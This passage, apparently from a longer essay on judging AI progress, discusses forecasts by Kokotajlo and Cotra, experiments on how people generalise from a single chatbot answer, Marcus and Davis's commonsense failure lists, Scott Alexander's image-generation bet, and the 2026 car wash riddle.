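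Kokotajlo replied that he had never claimed AI was reliable. He too had predicted unreliable AI in the near term, with reliability coming after AI had greatly accelerated its own development. He conceded that unreliability would cause a delay. He expected that by the end of 2025 an AI might excel on research benchmarks and write its own machine-learning papers, but that the papers would be buggy and mostly banal, and an AI company would dismiss the idea of putting it in charge of expensive computing. He thought it might be about two more years before AI could do the work properly.

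This answer is convincing about today's mistakes, because both sides predicted them, but less so about the acceleration itself, which unreliable AI would have to produce. Redwood Research also estimated that the length of task AI can manage is two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's tasks. By that estimate and the factor of 20, an agent that completes half of METR's ten-hour tasks would manage 200-hour tasks when the work is easy to check, but only three- to five-hour tasks on typical work inside the company. How soon research could be automated depends heavily on whether most of it is more like the easily checked work or the typical internal work.

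An inability to learn on the job could limit AI both as an assistant and as a researcher. Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) reports that its host spent probably more than a hundred hours building small AI tools for editing the show, and that trying to make them useful lengthened his timelines. He thinks large firms haven't transformed their work with AI because current models lack some fundamental abilities, starting with continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience. A hundred hours on real work is much better evidence than a spot check. If he is right about the cause, the lack of good assistants is also evidence about AI's ability to do research, since a new researcher who forgot each day's lessons would make little progress.

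### Shopping and booking agents in 2026

AI companies had encouraged expectations like Cotra's. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport recalls OpenAI's product chief saying that in 2025 ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

At the end of that year, Cotra was still pretty sure that AI couldn't organise a child's birthday party with about twenty guests, including finding a date, tracking replies and ordering food within a budget and dietary limits. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she gave about an 80% chance that it could by the end of 2026, but thought a wedding with 100 guests would probably still be too much. The best model measured by then could complete about half of the programming tasks that take a person nearly five hours. She had once expected a usable shopping agent when models could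 do the same for half-hour tasks. Organising a party is harder than buying a plane ticket, so the comparison is rough, but AI's coding ability clearly got further ahead of its ability to run errands than she had forecast.

The same piece complicates her earlier lesson that AI's benchmark scores rise faster than its usefulness. Her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. She predicted that the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach about $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion, though she suspected that her starting figure was too low. Customers evidently found AI useful, but the revenue figures don't show how much came from programmers and how much from people booking travel.

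Kokotajlo believes that assistants have now arrived. He called 2026 the year of the AI assistant when he went through his old story with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and Collier agreed that this prediction was spot-on. In a later comment under the dialogue, Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached his fourth stage, a few months late and without true continual learning. A reader replied that this seemed accurate for people who code and asked whether it was true of anyone else. Erdil had warned in 2023 that the stages were too vague to tell easily whether they had happened.

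*AI 150 While Claude Codes*, a newsletter issue, relays that Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus features in 40% of sessions in Amazon's mobile app. That is a lot of use, but usage figures don't show how well an assistant can shop on its own. Someone might ask Rufus which kettle is quieter and then buy it themselves. A success rate would be much more informative. It could be measured by giving several agents the same hundred errands and counting how often the right item or booking arrives at the right price without the user stepping in.

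Events have favoured Kokotajlo on the order of technologies. Coding came well before errands, and 2026 was a better guess for assistants than 2024, so their absence in 2024 should have been given a ratio closer to 0.94 than to 0.33. But he also forecast that assistants would come a year or two before superintelligence, so Cotra's argument now applies to his view. If people who don't program still can't leave a flight booking to an agent at the end of 2026, superintelligence by the end of 2027 becomes unlikely by his own reckoning. He could reply that research may be automated without any consumer assistant, as in the coding-first route. Assistants would then no longer be much of a test of his view, which would have to be judged by how well AI does research.

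## Experiments on what people infer from a single answer

Cotra and Kokotajlo argued about how a missing product should affect a forecast. People who see a chatbot get one question right or wrong usually draw a conclusion immediately, and several groups of researchers have run experiments to find out what they conclude. The results mainly concern the first of the two inferences behind everyday arguments about AI, from what a product did to what the model can do.

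### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for the way people judge from a model's answer to one question whether it will answer another correctly. The function takes both questions and the model's answer to the first, and gives the probability that the person now assigns to the model answering the second correctly. Subtracting the probability they assigned before seeing the answer gives the effect of that answer.

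To measure this, the researchers asked survey respondents to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. Respondents then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model. Each person judged 15 pairs of questions, and the survey collected 18,972 judgements in total. The questions came from 79 tasks. Of these, 57 belong to MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions on subjects from mathematics to law, and 22 belong to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks meant to be difficult for language models.

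In a pilot that paired questions at random, most answers to one question did not change anyone's estimate for the other. People do not think, for example, that an answer about a sitcom is evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and mostly used those pairs in later questions. As a result, their data contain far more changed estimates than random pairs would produce.

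Wrong answers affected people's beliefs more than right ones did. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted a change of belief with an average probability of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures may be too high because BERT was trained on the enriched data, but the survey responses showed the same asymmetry. For example, people who see a model get a basic question about colour wrong should also doubt its ability to answer chemistry questions, but a correct answer should hardly change their expectations.

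That is a sensible way to judge a person. In a small side experiment with 585 pairs of questions on chemistry and logic, Vafa and colleagues found that the more confident people were that another person would answer correctly, the more often that person did. For language models, the relationship between confidence and accuracy was much less clear.

### How a better model can do worse

People who misjudge what a model can do may give it the wrong work. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which a person would learn first. After a few questions, the user correctly concludes that the first model can do only arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second can do all mathematics.

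Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind. The first model gets only the arithmetic questions and answers all 100 correctly. The second gets all 300 and answers 200 correctly. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but it gives the user 100 wrong answers along with the 100 extra right ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, the user would have been better off with the weaker model.

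The researchers then tested eight real models. Their score is high when people are confident about questions that the model gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. They varied how much the wrong answers counted. Each weighting corresponds to a user who relies on the model only above some level of confidence, so 50% means that right and wrong answers count equally, and 99% that a wrong answer counts 99 times as much. These are the scores of five of the models at those two levels, with sizes in billions of parameters (B) where the developers published them:

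| Model | Score at 50% | Score at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when the penalty for mistakes was small and the worst when it was largest. It still led at 90%, but several smaller models scored higher at 95%. The researchers concluded that large models can give people false confidence.

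The table does show the reversal, but it is very small. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and a score of 0.38 or 0.39 means people would have given the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by one or two percentage points of confidence in a sample of 500 pairs, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates rather than people's own reports. It is safer to conclude that people were about equally bad at spotting the questions each model would get wrong, even though GPT-4 was far more capable than Alpaca.

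### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

People may make these mistakes because they assume that what is hard for them is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this "human projection". They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. It failed about a fifth of the problems, almost regardless of how hard they were for people.

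Participants instead expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that humans find harder. The 911 who predicted its results gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. Another 222 predicted the results of a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty.

Dreyfuss and Raux then showed participants one result, either a success or a failure, on either an easy or a hard problem, and measured how their prediction for a different problem changed. In this part, 809 participants judged ChatGPT and 231 judged people. As the researchers had predicted, a success raised expectations more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. According to their regressions, a success on a problem that 90% of people fail raised expectations of ChatGPT by about 13 percentage points more than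 a success on one that 10% fail. For failures, the same difference in difficulty changed the effect by only about 6 points.

The bias can therefore make people too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. Someone who dismisses a chatbot for miscounting letters is making the same mistake as someone who sees it solve an olympiad problem and assumes it can do anything easier. The experiment suggests that the error is larger in the second case, although people in Vafa and colleagues' survey changed their minds more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

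Projection also affected what people did. In a further experiment, participants chose between a person and an AI for 60 problems and saw whether each choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to choose people for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI will never settle on this policy, because they assume that whichever is better at one kind of problem is also better at the other. When the researchers called the AI "Morgan" and presented it as human-like, 34% of 59 participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% of 58 when they presented the same AI as a "black box". In an earlier, larger sample, participants also over-used the AI less when it was a black box, but they were no more likely to choose the best policy. The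 researchers attributed this lack of improvement to participants misjudging which problems were hard for people.

A field experiment with 905 current or expectant parents used real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Everyone saw useless answers, but some were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is useless but understandable, while a recommendation for baby food is bizarre. After understandable mistakes, 49% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% after bizarre ones, even though most of Dewey's answers were very helpful and other parents had rated the two kinds of mistake as equally useless.

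In an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux suggested that developers could train models to avoid the mistakes that damage trust most, instead of just raising the share of good answers. That might be good product design, but it would make spot checks even less informative, because a model could stop making silly mistakes without becoming more capable overall, and casual users would see this as a large improvement.

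### Easy and hard errors in 2026

A more recent experiment did not find the expected effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. A higher bid meant they expected the tool to work more often.

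The researchers registered four hypotheses in advance:

- More errors would lower bids. The results supported this, with average bids of $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21 after one, three and five errors.
- Errors on easy tasks would lower bids more than errors on hard ones. This failed. The averages were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.16).
- The effect of difficulty would be larger after several errors than after one. This failed too (p = 0.73).
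- Errors on easy tasks would do at least as much damage as two additional errors on hard tasks, give or take $0.05. This held for three easy errors against five hard ones, but not for one against three.

The partial support for the last hypothesis means little, because the $0.05 margin is nearly as large as the whole drop in bids between one error and five. The lack of support for the second hypothesis matters more, because the study had a better than 80% chance of detecting an effect of about $0.05. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to have a large effect in this setting, though it could have a small one.

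Difficulty did affect some of the other results. Easy errors lowered participants' survey ratings of how useful AI is to them. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five easy errors also lowered bids significantly more than five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. They suggest that people may tolerate an AI's strange strengths and weaknesses as long as the pattern is clear, as they do with a calculator.

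A simpler possible explanation for the two experiments' different findings is that Dreyfuss and Raux showed participants a single new result before asking for their prediction, while Anthis and colleagues showed ten and then a summary with the percentage of errors. Someone who knows that a tool failed three times in ten has less need to guess its ability from how silly one failure looked. If this is right, people are most likely to be misled when they see one striking answer without knowing how often such answers occur.

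Feedback partly corrects people's estimates of how well an AI performs. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people estimate how many of 12 trivia questions an AI or another person had answered correctly, over 16 rounds. Without feedback, they expected the AI to beat their own score by 3 questions and another person to beat it by 0.8. With feedback, their estimates adjusted quickly over the first four to six rounds, but after all 16 they still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 questions above equally accurate people.

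Ordinary experience may not work as well as feedback of this kind. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in problems about risk, patience and generosity. Their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and people with more experience of AI were no more accurate. The problems have no right answers, so the study tested beliefs about an AI's preferences, not its abilities. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that using a chatbot every day is enough to make someone a good judge of it.

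### Potemkin understanding

People may misjudge AI by treating it like a person, and Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams rely on the same assumption. An exam can test only a tiny part of a subject, which is enough for students because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, a student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong, so a teacher needs to check only one of them.

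"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls a set of questions a "keystone" if no person could answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but it completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme and then recognised that the word did not rhyme. The paper concludes that tests made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

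Strictly, the argument requires slightly less than this. An exam would still be valid for a model that made errors no person would make, as long as every such misunderstanding caused at least one wrong answer. But nobody designed the exams to catch such errors, so there is no particular reason to expect that they do.

To see how common the problem is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% when asked to edit one, and they misclassified just over a quarter of the examples they were shown, compared with the half that random guessing would get wrong. Adding several classification questions to the definition question improved predictions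 of later performance only modestly.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had no human comparison group. The researchers cite failures that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not measure how often people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet fail to write one. Some of the 40% may therefore reflect the ordinary gap between knowing a definition and using it. The rates also describe models that are now well behind the best current ones, though the argument about validity does not depend on the rates.

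The argument also applies more to successes than to failures, and it does not make benchmarks useless. As the researchers say, a model that gets 95% on a sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions of the same kind. But the score does not guarantee that the model can do the work that a person with that score would be qualified to do.

### From one model to the pace of progress

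These experiments measured participants' beliefs about the next question, diagram or choice, usually for one model at one time. None asked how fast AI is improving or when it might transform the world. Someone might lose all confidence in a chatbot without changing their view of the field, and some people may have no view of the field at all.

If people do carry the same habit over to forecasts, it could matter a lot. In the first example with invented numbers, a capable frontier model still led to a failed request 60% of the time, and the failure lowered a 30% belief in "near" to 27%. Now suppose that the request is easy for people, and that the user therefore thinks a capable model would lead to failure only 10% of the time:

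> probability of the failure if near = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18
>
> probability of the failure if far = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42

The likelihood ratio is now 0.43, so the same failure lowers the user's belief to about 16%. The arithmetic is correct, and the only mistake is the 10% figure.

Dreyfuss and Raux come closest to addressing pace, with a theoretical model of an AI that gradually improves. In their model, people who assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI adopt it later than they should, then use it for everything, including tasks that people still do better. To them, steady progress would look like a long disappointment followed by a sudden breakthrough. To test this, researchers would need to show people successive AI systems' answers to the same questions and ask after each one how soon they expect AI to transform the world.

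## Gary Marcus's failure lists and Scott Alexander's bets

Between 2020 and 2025, critics and defenders of AI argued publicly about its mistakes and tested the same short prompts on one model after another. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote prompts that almost any adult could complete sensibly and publicised the wrong answers. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried their prompts on a newer model, then bet that a similar weakness in AI art would disappear within three years.

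### Trophies, grape juice and a table saw

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of failures by GPT-2, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text a user typed. In one prompt, two trophies were on a table and another was added, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Another prompt began "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent", and GPT-2 added "Creole". Marcus had already found that it could complete such sentences for famous places, answering "Greek" for Athens. Its failure with Mykonos, a small Greek island, suggested that GPT-2 had learned which words often appear together but little about where people speak which language.

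Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had been an enormous test of whether a system can learn to understand the world from data alone, without built-in knowledge, and that so far the test had failed. He thought it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

OpenAI announced GPT-3 that May. It did not give Marcus and Davis access, so the researcher Douglas Summers-Stay ran 157 tests for them in August. They published their conclusions in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in MIT Technology Review. In one test, someone absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. Marcus and Davis called GPT-3 "a fluent spouter of bullshit" and said it was not a reliable interpreter of the world.

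People who share a chatbot's blunder rarely mention its good answers. Marcus and Davis published every prompt and answer from their 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts it handled well and kept no record of them. They firmly discouraged researchers from using the collection to measure progress.

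The full list also shows how much a single answer could depend on the settings. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once at "temperature 0", where the model always takes the most probable next word, and once with some randomness. GPT-3 gave the table saw answer at temperature 0. With randomness, it proposed taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. It failed the grape juice prompt at both settings.

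### The retests

In June 2022 Alexander gave the old prompts to OpenAI's latest version of GPT-3 and published the answers in *My Bet* (2022). Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marked them. It now answered that there were three trophies and that the person from Mykonos spoke Greek. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, Alexander gave it 4.5. The half mark was for a prompt about a lawyer with stained trousers and an elegant bathing suit. The newer model's answer still had him wear the bathing suit to court, but added that this would not normally be appropriate.

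A few months earlier, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, had raised the suspicion that OpenAI was patching famous failures. It reported that GPT-3 had once given rambling answers when asked to explain absurd correlations, but now gave the same sensible sentence every time. Alexander tried a similar example of his own alongside each of the GPT-2 prompts and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand.

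Alexander saw a cycle in these results. A company shows off a new model, and a critic finds trivial tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence. Then a larger model of much the same kind succeeds at them, and the critic moves on to slightly less trivial tasks. He therefore expected larger models to fix the current mistakes too. He admitted that this did not prove Marcus wrong about intelligence, since a programmer could fix any particular mistake in ELIZA, an early chatbot, without making it intelligent. But he thought Marcus's examples could not show what AI lacked if the next model got each one right within a year or two. This claim overstated his results, because by his own marking the newer model still failed two of the nine prompts outright and one of the six.

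Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. He agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right, but saw "zero qualitative change". He argued that the newer models had more text in which to find patterns but still had no model of the world, so anyone could make them fail with a new prompt. Davis had just asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again and told it to think step by step, and it answered that a new cow would take nine months to be born.

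Davis also pointed out that Alexander's retest could not have revealed answers that had become worse, because Alexander tried only prompts that the old model got wrong. When Davis went through the whole set from the Technology Review article, he found fewer absurd answers and some old failures now correct, but some answers had become worse. The overall improvement was much smaller than Alexander's six prompts suggested.

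Retesting only the prompts a model failed can also make it seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model answers every prompt correctly half the time, at random. If a tester retries only its failures, the model will get about half of them right. A similar effect probably helped Alexander's score. He gave full marks for four of the six GPT-3 prompts. For two of those, the table in the doorway and a glass of lemonade stirred with a cigarette, Marcus and Davis had already recorded a success by the original GPT-3 at the other setting. Alexander was right that models were improving, but these six answers are poor evidence of how fast.

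### What a success or a failure can prove

Alexander also reworded some of the prompts. Marcus had written about someone who leaves their keys in a pub and goes home, and the newer GPT-3 put the keys in the person's purse. After two rewordings, Alexander asked a plain question about keys left on a table in a bar, and the model answered correctly. The original failure came at least partly from a prompt that read like the start of a story.

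Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, had experimented with GPT-3 since June 2020 and documented how to get its best answers and users' common mistakes. He concluded that sampling answers from a model can prove that it has knowledge, but not that it lacks it. The blog post *GPT-3* (2020) made the latter point more bluntly, saying that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

Even repeating a prompt may not help. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* pointed out that at temperature 0 a model can give a wrong answer every time to a question it would nearly always get right under better settings. In a simplified example, a model gives 30% probability to a wrong answer with only one wording and 10% to each of seven wordings of the right answer. All eight begin with different words. With random sampling the model is right 70%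 of the time, but at temperature 0 it always picks the wrong answer, because no single wording of the right one is as probable.

The first half of Gwern's rule is less reliable, since memorisation and cherry-picking can both produce a success. Bowman warned of both in 2023 in "Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models", one of which is that brief interactions with the models are often misleading. If a model guesses among five plausible numbers of trophies, it has a 20% chance of being right on one try and an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten. Luck is a much less likely explanation for a correct long proof, since there are so many ways to get one wrong. A long answer can still come from memorised text, though, and a tester usually can't search the training data to check.

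Even a success that isn't due to luck may show a narrower ability than the tester thinks. GPT-2 could correctly identify Greek as the language spoken in Athens, but Marcus found out that this ability did not extend very far only when the model failed on Mykonos. A failure can therefore be informative when paired with a success on a nearly identical task, because the tester can't easily blame the wording.

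Repeated failures are also stronger evidence than a single one, if the prompts differ enough. Suppose a capable model would fail any one wording of a question 60% of the time. If the wordings were independent, it would fail six in a row less than 5% of the time, so a tester who saw six failures could reasonably start to doubt that the model was capable. Without such a limit, defenders of AI could explain away any failure by saying a better prompt must exist.

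### Failures that outlive their models

People also keep citing failures after the models have changed. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, showed that researchers do this too. In 2017, Jia and Liang found that adding a distracting sentence to a reading-comprehension passage could fool the best systems. The strongest system they studied fell from a score of 81 to 39 on one version of the test. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on that version, making about half as many errors. Researchers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems", often without naming the system that Jia and Liang had tested.

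Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Researchers could have analysed DeBERTa with the same methods. Careful analysis takes time, and Bowman accepted that some delay was justifiable. But readers of this literature would have been comparing the latest models' successes with the weaknesses of models about three years older.

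He was equally critical of tests that researchers build from one model's failures. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect enough of them to make a test on which it scores zero. Someone could even build such a test for a careful human. Marcus and Davis's list has a mild form of this problem, since they removed the prompts that AI Dungeon could handle. This is one reason their 45% success rate is such weak evidence about GPT-3's common sense.

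Bowman worried that researchers who deny that a system works will lose the trust of people who can see it working, and that nobody will then listen when they warn that it does harm. He also worried that they might leave society unprepared for more capable systems. In 2025 the LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* made a similar complaint about Marcus.

### The bet on image generators

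Alexander's bet began with a failed attempt to design a stained-glass window. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could draw a woman, a raven and a library, but it could not reliably put them together as he had asked, and once merged the woman with the bird. Researchers call this missing skill compositionality. A commenter named Vitor thought that it required an internal model of the world and that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", or as hard as building general AI. In June 2022 he and Alexander agreed on a bet with these terms:

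- **Prompts.** A stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth; an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat; digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail; a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox with lipstick on; and a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball.
- **Pass rule.** The model draws ten images for each prompt. Alexander wins if, for at least three of the five prompts, one of the ten is correct in every particular.
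- **Deadline.** 1 June 2025, using the best image generator of that date, which Alexander could choose.
- **Stake and judge.** $100, with Gwern to settle any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. He judged that Google's Imagen had passed on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Parti, another Google model, passed on two prompts and drew a correct picture for a third on its eleventh image, but only the first ten counted.

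Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge each picture. Only the cat clearly passed. The workers split five to five on the best llama, partly over whether the globe near its tail was a bell, and none of them saw a farmer. Surge AI had also shown workers the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned a cathedral, lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. Alexander withdrew his claim.

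Alexander came closer to winning over the next two years. Edwin Chen, who ran the Surge AI evaluations, reported another failure in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024). He passed DALL-E 3 on two prompts, although users of a prediction market had put the chance of a win by then at 62%. In December 2024, a LessWrong reader scored Google's Imagen 3 at four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, but Alexander later gave it three.

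On the agreed date, GPT-4o drew all five images correctly, each on the first try. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* quotes Gwern's ruling that Alexander had clearly won, with a small allowance for a yellow tint that made it harder to call the ball red. Vitor conceded the bet.

### What the written rule added

The prompts in the bet were as casual as any spot check, but Alexander and Vitor had written them down with a pass rule, so nobody could choose easier or harder ones after seeing the results. Each new model also took the same test, so the scores show a rate of progress, from none out of five for DALL-E 2 to five out of five for GPT-4o in three years. Most importantly, the rule made it possible for Alexander to be wrong. Without it, his September 2022 announcement would have shown only that a model could produce impressive pictures.

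The rule did not specify who should score the pictures. Alexander, who wanted to win, gave Imagen three out of five, but workers with no stake in the bet gave the same pictures one. He also changed the terms to allow robots, claimed victory and withdrew the claim, all without consulting Vitor. He apologised for this in *Open Thread 390*.

Allowing ten tries for each prompt also made the standard lower than it sounds. If only one image in ten is correct, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the chance of passing on at least three of five prompts is about 77%. A model that was wrong nine times out of ten would probably have met the standard. GPT-4o succeeded on the first try for all five prompts, which is much better evidence of a dependable skill than the bet required.

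The outcome is strong evidence against Vitor's suggestion that the problem was AI-complete, unless GPT-4o was itself a general AI. It is weaker evidence about how near transformative AI is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2022 Alexander had a 95% chance of winning if transformative AI was near and a 75% chance if it was far. Someone who put the probability of "near" at 30% should then have raised it to about 35% when he won, but lowered it to about 8% if he had lost. This reverses Gwern's asymmetry for forecasting, because a loss would have changed the estimate more than the win did. A single failed prompt proves little, but if the best models had still failed after three years of work and ten tries per prompt, bad prompting would have been an unlikely explanation.

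### Marcus's reply and his forecast for 2027

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (July 2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but said he had always thought it was a stupid one. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data (contamination). Developers can also create extra data to fix any known failure. Marcus objected most to Alexander's opening line, which described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". He argued that success on five prompts does not show mastery of a general skill.

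Alexander answered that GPT-4o also succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus's own tests support this, since GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which was not one of the bet's five prompts. Memorising those five therefore can't fully explain its success.

Marcus was right about mastery, however. He asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and GPT-4o failed four times in a row. Alexander had found a similar limit when he asked for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball, reading a newspaper with a particular headline and carrying a raven with a key in its mouth. GPT-4o could not get everything right. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected models to solve it by planning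 a picture and drawing it in parts. Marcus blamed limitations inherent in large language models. In *Not on the Best Path*, he had told Hoffmann that they had reached a "point of diminishing returns".

These explanations lead to different forecasts. Marcus said he had found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, which he said would be much harder with real AGI. He predicted that finding such failures would still be easy at the end of 2027. That forecast has more than a year left, and people were still finding simple failures in 2026, such as wrong answers about whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

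It is a better forecast than the one Marcus offered to bet on in 2022, which was that he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander could have agreed with that one, since he expected each new model to have new failures. The time it takes to find a failure can at least change gradually as models improve. But Marcus and Alexander would need to define "easy" before anyone sees the results. They could agree on who writes the prompts, how long the prompts may be, how many attempts each model gets and who marks the answers. They would also need to count the prompts the model gets right, which Marcus and Davis did not do when they tried their prompts on AI Dungeon.

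## The car wash question

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car, then added: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Karpathy mentioned this riddle when he described the silly mistakes of voice mode.

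According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, most reactions fell into two camps. Sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent, and defenders blamed the people who wrote the prompt for leaving out information. Researchers then repeated the question many times, changed one part of it at a time and put it to thousands of people.

### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

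An earlier riddle had a much simpler explanation. When people asked chatbots in 2024 how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", they often answered two instead of three. Before text reaches a language model, software cuts it into chunks called tokens, often a whole word or a piece of one, and replaces each chunk with a number. "Strawberry" may reach the model as two or three numbers that don't show its letters, so the model can count the r's only if it has learned the spelling of each chunk.

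That failure showed how models take in text, but very little about how well they reason. A model that first spelled the word out letter by letter could usually count its letters correctly. Tokens can't explain the car wash answers, because that riddle doesn't require knowledge of spelling.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

The best-known test of the riddle is Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a post from Opper, which sells access to many companies' models through one service. Each model was given the question with no other instructions and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. Opper also sells tools for giving models extra context, which the post recommends as a remedy for failures like this one.

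On a single try, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then ran the question ten more times on every model. Five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), and 33 were wrong every time. Most wrong answers said that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

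The results don't follow the models' age or general ability very well. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were wrong every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, had a perfect score, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. Someone who judged OpenAI's progress by this question alone would have concluded that its models were getting worse.

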